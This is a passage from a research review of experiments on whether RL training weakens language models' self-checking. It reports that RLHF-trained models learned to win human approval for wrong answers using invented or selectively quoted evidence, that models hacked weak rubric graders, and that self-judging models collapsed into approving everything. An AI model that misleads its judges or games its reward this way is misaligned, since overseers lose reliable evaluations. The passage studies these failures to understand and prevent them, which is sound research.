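### Arguments written for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a different pressure, because the reward depends on whether a response convinces someone. The best-known experiment on this predates reasoning models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise.

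In the first task, a version of LLaMA-2-7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Strictly speaking, this was an outcome reward with a weak checker, but it predicted people's judgements almost as well as one person's judgements predicted another's.

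Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program, to judge responses from before and after training without knowing which model had written each one. Participants had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Responses approved | Wrong judgements | Wrong responses accepted |
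|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In one case the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed.

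Changes in the responses explain this. Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. After training, they were consistent and supported by invented or selectively quoted evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" seemed conclusive. The programs became harder to follow, with fewer separate functions, so judges relied on simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the program written after training passed 27% of the full set of tests and the one written before passed 58%, but only the later program passed every test its judge wrote.

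When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong responses misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between approval and correctness caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect probably depends on the judges' circumstances. They had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. Wen and colleagues note that they did not test more or less capable judges, or feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong. Their models are also small and old by current standards, so the figures are best read as showing that the effect can occur in an ordinary training process.

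A model can mislead its readers without having become worse at noticing its own errors. The question-answering task required the model to argue for whichever answer it chose, and training improved those arguments. Nobody asked the model to judge the answers it was defending, so its ability to recognize wrong ones could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. Training could still weaken this ability indirectly if it removes contradictions from wrong arguments but leaves the errors behind them, because a model rereading its own text would lose the same clues as a human reader.

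Wen and colleagues looked for a signal in the trained model's activations that its programs were wrong. They adapted a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to insert flaws into code, but it did little better than chance. The original probe was built from a model's activations when it answered yes or no to the question of whether it was a helpful AI. A method developed to recognise deliberate sabotage may miss an ordinary bug even if the activations carry information about it, so the result is only weak evidence that this information was absent.

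## Training experiments on solving and checking

A model that writes invalid steps may still recognise them as invalid when asked. The most direct test of whether training harms this ability is to reward a model only for solving problems and measure how well it judges solutions before and after. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They also ran the reverse, rewarding a model only for judging solutions and measuring how well it then solved problems.

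### Rewarding one skill and measuring the other

Chen and colleagues trained two copies each of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 steps of GRPO on competition mathematics. One copy received the usual outcome reward for solving problems. The other also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether they were right. A program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and the copy received a reward when its judgment matched the label.

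This second kind of training needs balanced data. A model's solutions are mostly wrong early in training and may be mostly right later. If 90% are right, a model that always answers "correct" earns 90% of the available reward without checking anything. Chen and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch, so giving the same answer every time earned only 50%. They also dropped malformed solutions and problems on which every attempt had failed, and drew the remaining solutions from many different problems.

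To compare the models as checkers, they used solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often each model's verdict was right.

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Training to solve problems left the smallest model's checking score unchanged, lowered the 3B model's by 4.6 points and raised the 7B model's by 4.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving does not make a model better at checking. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model's checking improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to check.

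The fall in the 3B model's ability to check solutions is the most direct evidence so far that outcome rewards can weaken checking. The model judged the same solutions before and after training, so the fall cannot be due to errors that were harder to spot. But this is a single result, reported without a margin of error, and the other two model sizes did not show it.

Accuracy can also change because a checker becomes more lenient or more strict. Suppose that 70% of the solutions are right, and that a checker approves 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 57%. If it becomes more lenient and approves 80% of the right solutions and 70% of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 65%, although it catches fewer errors and separates right from wrong no better. A change in leniency could explain the fall in the 3B model's accuracy or the rise in the 7B model's. The smallest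 model's 45.58% is worse than tossing a coin, so its verdicts must have tended to be wrong or often been unusable.

Chen and colleagues also tracked how well the 1.5B model judged its own solutions during training, and found no improvement as it learned to solve problems. However, the model's solutions change as it learns, so its errors may have become subtler. Its solving also improved little, so the result is only weak evidence that checking lags behind solving. Training to solve raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, measured by majority vote over several attempts, only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

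The same voting test shows whether a model's verdicts on its own work are useful. Adding the solving-trained model's verdicts to its votes lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.2 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Adding the checking-trained model's verdicts to its votes raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and made no difference on Minerva.

These labels all depend on the final answer, so a model would earn full reward for approving the derivation about (x − 1)(x − 3). The experiment therefore measures how well a model detects wrong answers, which is only part of noticing a failed step.

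### What training to check did for solving

On average across six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained only to check solutions were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and they wrote much less.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
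| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Results varied across the benchmarks included in the averages. The 7B model trained to check scored higher on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%).

The transfer from checking to solving is less surprising if checking an answer often means solving the problem again. In the paper's notation, the model judges a proposed solution without seeing the reasoning trace that produced it. The less working the solution shows, the more of the problem the model has to redo to judge it. Training to check would then include a lot of practice at solving.

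Chen and colleagues think the traces are shorter because the model learns when a check is needed and stops adding checks that change nothing. But these averages compare two trained models. Outcome rewards tend to lengthen traces, as they did in *DeepSeek-R1*, so part of the gap may come from longer traces in the models trained to solve.

A further test supports their explanation more directly. Chen and colleagues collected traces from the 7B model on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as unfinished openings with mistakes inserted, and asked models to continue them. The checking-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than either the original model or the solving-trained one. Training to solve helped only slightly, but it did not make models more likely to follow a bad opening to a wrong answer. The test doesn't measure detection alone, because a model can recover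 from a bad opening by starting over without identifying the mistake.

Chen and colleagues got modest further gains by alternating between the two kinds of training. Compared with training to solve alone, this raised average accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7%, from 28.5% to 29.4% and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the three model sizes. Using both rewards in every training step worked less well and lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 37.2%.

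### Checkers that fall behind

When one model's solutions are used to train another, or the same model in a different role, the checker has to keep up with the solver. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models without reference answers. When a model's attempts mostly agreed, they used the most common answer as the label. When the attempts disagreed, the model checked the leading candidates and chose among them.

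In one comparison, Li, Shan and colleagues froze the checker while the solver kept learning. The frozen checker's share of correct verdicts fell as the solver improved, while a checker trained alongside the solver got steadily better. The frozen checker's weights never changed, so its accuracy fell only because the solutions changed, as in the invented example where training removed most of the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

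The same paper claims that models are generally better at checking than at solving, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. Its evidence is that when a model's attempts disagreed, the answer its checker chose was right more often than the most common answer, by more than 5 percentage points at best. When the attempts mostly agreed, the checker barely improved accuracy. This finding and Chen and colleagues' can both be true, because a checker can choose better than a vote when attempts disagree and still approve many wrong solutions.

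A frozen checker can also have weaknesses that a solver learns to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and science questions, with another model grading each response against a rubric. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of stronger graders improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close together. Even so, the panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the rubric points that this grader newly credited during training.

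Updating a weak checker helps, but does not make it strong. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an automated search modified small programs to raise the scores a learned checker gave them. With a frozen checker, the programs' true score stalled at 0.178. Correcting the checker with real results after each round raised this score to 0.297, compared with 0.869 for a checker that made no mistakes.

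Another approach is to have the model compare its solutions in pairs instead of rating each one separately. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has no stable scale for separate ratings, and therefore often overrates plausible wrong solutions. Pairwise comparison raised the accuracy of the chosen answer by up to 10% over separate ratings. They also trained a single model both to solve problems and to compare the solutions it was producing during training, which improved its first attempts at programming problems by up to 8.7% over ordinary reinforcement learning. But comparing solutions produces a winner even when all of them are wrong, so this skill is more useful for choosing an answer than for noticing that none is correct.

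### When a model approves everything

The risks are greater when a model's reward depends on its own verdicts about its responses. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". Their model, Command R7B, wrote a response, judged it against a checklist of the requirements, and was rewarded for the share it judged to be met.

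The measured reward rose while the responses got worse. On IFEval, a test where a program checks whether responses meet the stated requirements, the score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the model learns to approve nearly every response on every requirement.

One cause is that the writer and the judge share biases. A model that treats "at most 100 words" as "about 100 words" will write 110 words and then approve them. Its mistaken approvals therefore fall mostly on the responses it is most likely to write, and training reinforces those responses. A judge that did well on a general test set could still do badly on these responses.

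The other cause is that the reward can rise in two ways. In simplified form, training tries to increase

J = Σ π(y | x) · v(x, y), summed over the possible responses y,

where π is the probability that the model writes response y and v is the approval it gives. When the judge is a separate, fixed model, training can change only π. Here both depend on the same parameters.

Suppose that 60% of a model's responses are good, and that it approves 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Its average reward is 0.70. If it learns to write good responses 70% of the time, the reward rises to 0.75. If it instead becomes more lenient, approving 95% of the good responses and 60% of the bad ones, the reward rises to 0.81 with no improvement in the writing. The objective does not favour writing better responses over becoming more lenient. Once the model approves almost everything, all the responses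 in a group get nearly the same reward, and GRPO can no longer use the rewards to select which ones to reinforce.

Another run by Dash and colleagues helps separate the two causes. A fixed copy of the original model judged the responses, so the judge shared the writer's initial biases but could not become more lenient. After 200 steps, the IFEval score was 73.8%, almost exactly where it started. Shared biases seem to have made the reward useless, but the collapse seems to have also required a judge that could change. The comparison is only suggestive because the runs differed in length and other details.

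Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding three things:

- The model judged each requirement several times, which made the verdicts less noisy.
- It also trained as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where its verdicts were clear enough.
- A penalty discouraged "yes" votes on responses that had failed at least one requirement.

With all of these, the IFEval score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. When the penalty was too strong, the judge rejected good work and the score rose less. With a separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 84.0% after 200 steps.

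Chen and colleagues' models had no comparable incentive to approve everything, because a program checked each verdict and half of the solutions were wrong. Training on a model's own verdicts appears to need at least some labels that the model cannot influence. The same applies to the rewards for calibrated confidence, which compare the model's stated confidence with the actual result.

### Learning to find the flaw

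A right-or-wrong label shows whether a solution failed, but not where. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get more detailed training data from the model itself. A model that cannot find an error unaided can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan used the model with a reference solution as a teacher, and trained the same model to produce the same criticism without seeing the reference. They also rewarded correct verdicts.

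The experiment used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, including some it had failed in all 32 attempts. The model wrote a solution, a checker accepted or rejected it with comments, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. When the checker was untrained, its scores for the revised solutions rose from round to round, but their accuracy stalled.

Accuracy on the less extreme problems was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest problems, it was 5.5% with the trained checker, about twice as high as with the untrained one. When both checkers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained checker were three to five times as likely to be right as those accepted by the untrained one. The gain was larger on the hardest science questions, where accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

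Rewarding verdicts alone helped only marginally, although the same kind of reward had clearly improved the verdicts of Chen and colleagues' models. The tasks differ because a model revising a solution needs to know what is wrong with it. Wu and Raghunathan confirmed this by giving the solver perfect verdicts and varying only the comments. Comments from the untrained checker added 5.2 points on the less extreme problems, and comments from the trained checker added another 3.2.

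The training shows that a model can learn from examples of correct criticism to find many of these errors unaided. This does not prove that the untrained model had noticed the errors and failed to report them, because it could use a reference solution to find the first line where the two solutions differ without understanding why that line is wrong.

Wu and Raghunathan also compared a model's checking before and after training. They trained Qwen3-8B on the problems with RLVR until it stopped improving, then had the trained model and the original each check the trained model's solutions. The revised solutions were slightly more accurate when the trained model did the checking. Like Chen and colleagues' 7B result, this suggests that outcome rewards can improve checking a little. However, the comparison didn't measure how many errors each checker found.

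Learning to use criticism also improved the solver's first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan continued training the solver with the checker's comments, but rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy before any checking rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the less extreme problems, while the same amount of additional RLVR did not improve it. The solver achieved most of this improvement when it was trained to criticise its own work, without any reference solutions. A model can therefore learn more from outcome rewards when it practises responding to identified mistakes.

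### Proof models rewarded for honest assessment

The problem is harder to avoid with proofs, because they often have no final answer for a program to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even those with obvious flaws. When their own proof-writing model wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found errors. They say that training on final answers fails to develop the ability to judge proofs. They do not report how well the models judged proofs before that training, so their findings cannot show that it made the models worse.

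Shao and colleagues began by training a checker. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and they rewarded the checker according to how close its score was to the mathematicians'. But the checker could still get that reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. So they trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When they added its judgment to the checker's reward, the average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the gain may come from the checker learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

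The proof writer then learned to assess itself. For a correctly formatted response, its reward was

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of its self-assessment. The table gives the highest reward available for each kind of proof, with m at its maximum of 1.

| Checker's score for the proof | Model claims a perfect proof | Model gives the checker's score |
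|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

This reward gives a model 0.24 for reporting an error it cannot repair, whereas a plain outcome reward gives it nothing. The model gets the most reward if it repairs the error. The incentive is still imperfect because, like the confidence reward in DCPO, it depends on an absolute distance. A model that gives its proof a higher probability of scoring 1 than 0 therefore maximizes its expected reward by rating the proof as perfect.

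As the proofs improved, the checker needed harder examples. Shao and colleagues had it examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. A proof with enough confirmed reports received the lowest score that those reports gave, and a proof with no confirmed flaws received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced those from mathematicians. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but a proof whose flaws the checker always missed would enter the training data labelled as perfect.

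The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded these proofs. The system used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem and checking each one 64 times.

The model usually identified real flaws in its proofs of problems it had not fully solved, while its complete solutions passed all 64 checks. This result is more relevant to self-monitoring, but the sample is small because only a handful of competition problems remained unsolved. Shao and colleagues also did not report a version trained without the self-assessment reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

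Later systems have used parts of this method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof checker, also trained with a meta-verifier, that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate readings. If each reading had an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. If each also had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound proof, the system would reject 34% of sound proofs. Readings by the same model are not independent, so repetition helps much less with an error that the model consistently overlooks.

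In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters without directly rewarding self-assessment. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning in which GPT-OSS-20B graded its proofs against a rubric. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could work through many rounds of summary and revision. A model can therefore learn to write good proofs without a direct reward for judging them. However, DeepSeekMath-V2 did receive such a reward, and the smaller model may have picked up some of the habit of judging proofs by imitating it.

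### Larger models

In models of up to 8 billion parameters, these experiments show that training to solve is an unreliable way to improve checking, and that training to check works much better. They do not show a general decline in checking, since the 3B model got worse at judging a fixed set of solutions but the 7B model got better, and Wu and Raghunathan's 8B model apparently did too. Larger models may gain more from outcome training because they already check well enough to benefit from it, but three sizes of one model family and a single 8B model are too few to establish this.

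There is less evidence on large models, although some developers have noticed the same gap. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model with 560 billion parameters. The team observed that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own work without a reference answer. When the model's progress stalled, they switched to rewarding it for checking its own attempts, with more weight on difficult cases, and found that it then learned faster. They don't report how well it checked before or after. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, the observation shows that a strong solver can be a poor checker, but it doesn't show what caused the weakness.

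To test whether frontier training makes a model worse at checking reasoning, researchers would need versions of the same large model saved before and after reinforcement learning. They would also need to test both versions on the same flawed solutions, including some with correct final answers. Developers routinely save such versions during training, but outside researchers usually have access only to the finished model.

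## Tests of whether models catch their own errors mid-derivation

The training experiments mostly asked models to judge finished solutions. A model might do this well and still miss an error while writing a solution, when it hasn't been asked to look for one. Most tests of whether models catch errors as they write use released models, so they show how well a model does this but not how its training changed that ability. A few compare related models that were trained differently.

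### Confidence stated after every step

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) prompted four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, the model gave one percentage for its confidence that the step was correct and another for its confidence that all the steps so far were correct. Each model tried each problem eight times. For each model, Theron kept only the problems it solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, so that every failure was on a problem the model could solve.

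Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each trace. It had the reference solution but could not see the confidence ratings. We tested it on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset in which people have marked the first error. It picked the right step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. Theron checked 30 of the new traces by hand and agreed with Claude on 28. Claude found errors in 2,017 traces. The confidence figures in the table are for the second rating, which covers all the steps so far.

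| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average confidence in sound traces | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Errors at which confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Matching sound steps with such a fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
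| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The models' confidence ratings barely changed when they made a mistake. Llama's ratings were slightly informative, since they fell noticeably about twice as often at errors as at matching correct steps, but more than 90% of its errors produced no such fall.

Theron counted every step after the first error as invalid too, so later steps were more likely to be invalid. A step's position alone predicted invalidity with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. The AUROC figures in the table remove this effect by comparing only steps at the same position.

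The models' ratings of individual steps were also inconsistent with their ratings of the whole trace. A model that is 99% sure of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only about 90% sure of all ten. Instead, the models gave nearly the same number for both. At the first error, Qwen's confidence in the whole trace was about 9 points higher than its step ratings implied. The models seem to have written these numbers largely out of habit, so the ratings are a poor measure of anything the models might have registered internally. Phi-4 wrote 100% almost every time, and a constant rating has an AUROC of 0.5 whether or not the model can recognise errors.

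Theron did not compare the ratings with the probabilities of the tokens the models wrote, or show the models their own steps again in a fresh conversation. Either test would help distinguish a failure to notice errors from a failure to report them. None of the four models is a reasoning model, and there are no measurements from before their training, so the result does not show that training caused the problem.

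### What happens when doubt comes from outside

Theron next took a sample of the faulty traces, cut each one off just after its first error, replaced both ratings with a chosen number and let the model continue. Doing the same to error-free traces showed how much false doubt reduces accuracy. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in the right answer.

| Model | After an error, 95% inserted | After an error, 10% inserted | After a sound step, 95% inserted | After a sound step, 10% inserted |
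|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low number raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, although it didn't indicate what was wrong. It also made the models abandon valid work. The effects were often larger when the model was instructed to re-examine its steps whenever its confidence was below 50%. With that instruction, Phi-4 corrected 38.5% of its errors with the low number, compared with 3.5% with the high one, but Llama's accuracy after sound steps fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

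Theron concludes that these models are limited because they fail to detect errors, not because they can't repair them. The claim about detection is well supported, at least for errors reported through stated confidence, but the claim about repair is less clear. Even when Theron inserted a sentence saying the step contained an error, the models reached the right answer at most 43% of the time, on problems they could sometimes solve from scratch.

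Theron also searched the models' continuations after a warning for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". When the warning included an instruction to re-examine and a confidence of 10%, such words appeared in 92.3% of Llama's continuations after an error and 91.7% of those after a sound step. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases. The models were responding to the stated confidence, and these words gave almost no information about whether there was an error to correct.

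An outside checker could insert such warnings, but they would help only if enough of them were justified. If a warning adds g percentage points of accuracy after an error and costs c points after a sound step, the share of justified warnings must exceed

c / (g + c).

For Llama with the ordinary instructions, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For Qwen it is 36%, because false doubt did less harm. The calculation covers a single warning placed exactly at the error, which is easier than checking a whole trace.

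### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but does not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own turn of a conversation or in the user's message. Tsui used three sets of errors: trivial ones such as 1 + 1 = 3, errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into solutions to school word problems, and genuine errors from solutions that another model had written.

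Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is

1 − (correction rate in the model's turn) / (correction rate in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own turn rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% of the time when it is in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 ordinary models was 64.5%, which does not mean that models leave 64.5% of their errors uncorrected.

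The result resembles the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. But Tsui's two conditions also differ in whether the model has to write more. In the printed example, the model's turn already contains a complete answer, "The answer is 3", and the model stops there. When this sentence is in the user's message, the model has to reply and so has a chance to work out the answer again. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from stopping early. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the error in the conversation.

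The inserted errors also make models look better at catching their own mistakes than they are. Tsui collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could evidently recognise these few, but they missed the rest even when someone else appeared to have made them. A model that would never write 1 + 1 = 3 can easily recognise that it is wrong, whereas its own mistakes are more likely to involve something it does not know or tends to misunderstand.

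Tsui attributes the blind spot to training text, which is the strongest link so far to the idea that polished text discourages self-correction. In five public collections used for ordinary instruction tuning, the median response contained no words such as "wait", "however" or "hmm". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median trace contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other, partly because traces are much longer.

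A training experiment supports the explanation. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, more than 98% of them from non-mathematical collections. The blind spot fell from 83% to 9% on the trivial errors, from 97% to 35% on the word problems and from 89% to 21% on the genuine errors. Such a large change from so little training suggests that the model already had some of the necessary knowledge but wasn't using it. The fine-tuned model still corrected only 23% of the genuine errors in its own turn. The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model, so it cannot show whether the earlier tuning had suppressed self-correction or failed to teach it.

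Adding the word "Wait" after the error had a similar effect without any training, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the error towards the pattern typical of a user's message, which made the models correct more errors in their own turn. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

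### Reasoning models on the same test

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Several of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were trained with outcome rewards, so this result counts against the idea that such rewards make a model less able to correct itself. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after an error in their own turn, averaged over the three sets. Qwen3's ordinary and reasoning versions are two modes of one model.

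| Ordinary model or mode | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Qwen3 uses the same weights in both modes, so the figures show that training had not removed its ability to recover from these errors. Whether the model used that ability depended on the markup that selects the mode, or on a single added word. Testing only the non-thinking mode would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

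It is less clear that outcome rewards cause the improvement. One of the models with a small blind spot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama from DeepSeek, had no reinforcement learning of its own and was instead trained to imitate 600,000 reasoning traces from a stronger model. Its blind spot on genuine errors was 0.5%, compared with 89% for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. Imitation can therefore remove most of the difference, although the traces came from a model trained with outcome rewards.

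A model with a blind spot near zero can still fail to correct many errors. The same DeepSeek model reached the right answer 48.9% of the time when a genuine error was in its own turn and 49.1% when it was in the user's message, so it failed about half the time in both cases.

Another difficulty is that the test counts only the final answer, so a model could pass by solving the problem again without working out what was wrong, just as Chen and colleagues' models could recover from corrupted openings by starting over. Every problem in the test contains an error, so a model that always started over would never be marked down for discarding sound reasoning. Theron's results on sound traces suggest that such false alarms can do substantial harm, at least in small models.

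Tsui's results rule out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a model trained on outcomes keeps to whatever it has already written. They fit a weaker version, in which reasoning training teaches a general habit of rechecking. Distinguishing that habit from error detection would require testing whether models recheck more often when there is an error.

### More self-correction, and what it predicts

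Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied this by labelling behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked whether each response contained behaviours such as correcting an earlier step, considering alternatives or expressing doubt. For each behaviour b, they then calculated

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

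Lift is easy to misread. For example, a hypothetical model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and corrects itself mostly on the hard ones.

| | Right with self-correction | Right without self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10 of 10 (100%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 16 of 40 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All questions | 26 of 50 (52%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

The lift over all questions is −26 points, even though self-correction is associated with a 10-point advantage on each kind of question. To address this, Nyandwi and colleagues also sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems and compared responses to the same problem. The table gives the results for language models, in percentage points.

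| Behaviour | Lift over all questions | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12 | +27 | +8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −14 | +1 | −9 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +80 | +31 | +52 |

The first three behaviours are the ones reasoning models show much more often than ordinary models. Depending on the test, self-correction appeared in about 21% to 55% of reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of ordinary models' responses. Nyandwi and colleagues emphasise that these behaviours do not have the highest lift. Expressions of doubt, in particular, were much more common in reasoning models but did not indicate a right answer.

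The figures for self-correction are more favourable to reasoning models. Among responses to the same question, those in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than those in which it did not. The difference was 8 points for the ordinary version. Many of these corrections may therefore have been useful. However, GPT-4o had the right answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have been more likely to count a change as a correction if it led to that answer.

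This knowledge is a bigger problem for the behaviour with the highest lift, for which GPT-4o judged whether a response's confidence suited the strength of its reasoning. If most responses are confident, a judge that knows an answer is wrong will usually call its confidence excessive, so the label is nearly equivalent to whether the answer is right. Over all questions, 99.6% of the responses whose confidence was judged suitable were right, compared with 20.0% of the rest.

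Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often a response ended in the right answer despite containing a failure, which they call recovery. On MATH-500, reasoning models did this 40.8% of the time and ordinary models 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, reasoning models did it less often than ordinary ones (11.1% against 24.5%). However, the list of failures includes "lucky guess", defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. The derivation about (x − 1)(x − 3) would count too, although the bad step is never noticed. Recovery in which the model notices its error must therefore be less common than these figures.

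Supervised fine-tuning can produce the extra self-correction without reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The version trained on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of its responses, while the version trained on ordinary responses did so in 1.0%. Tsui also found that imitating traces was enough to produce corrections.

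### Whether reflections change answers

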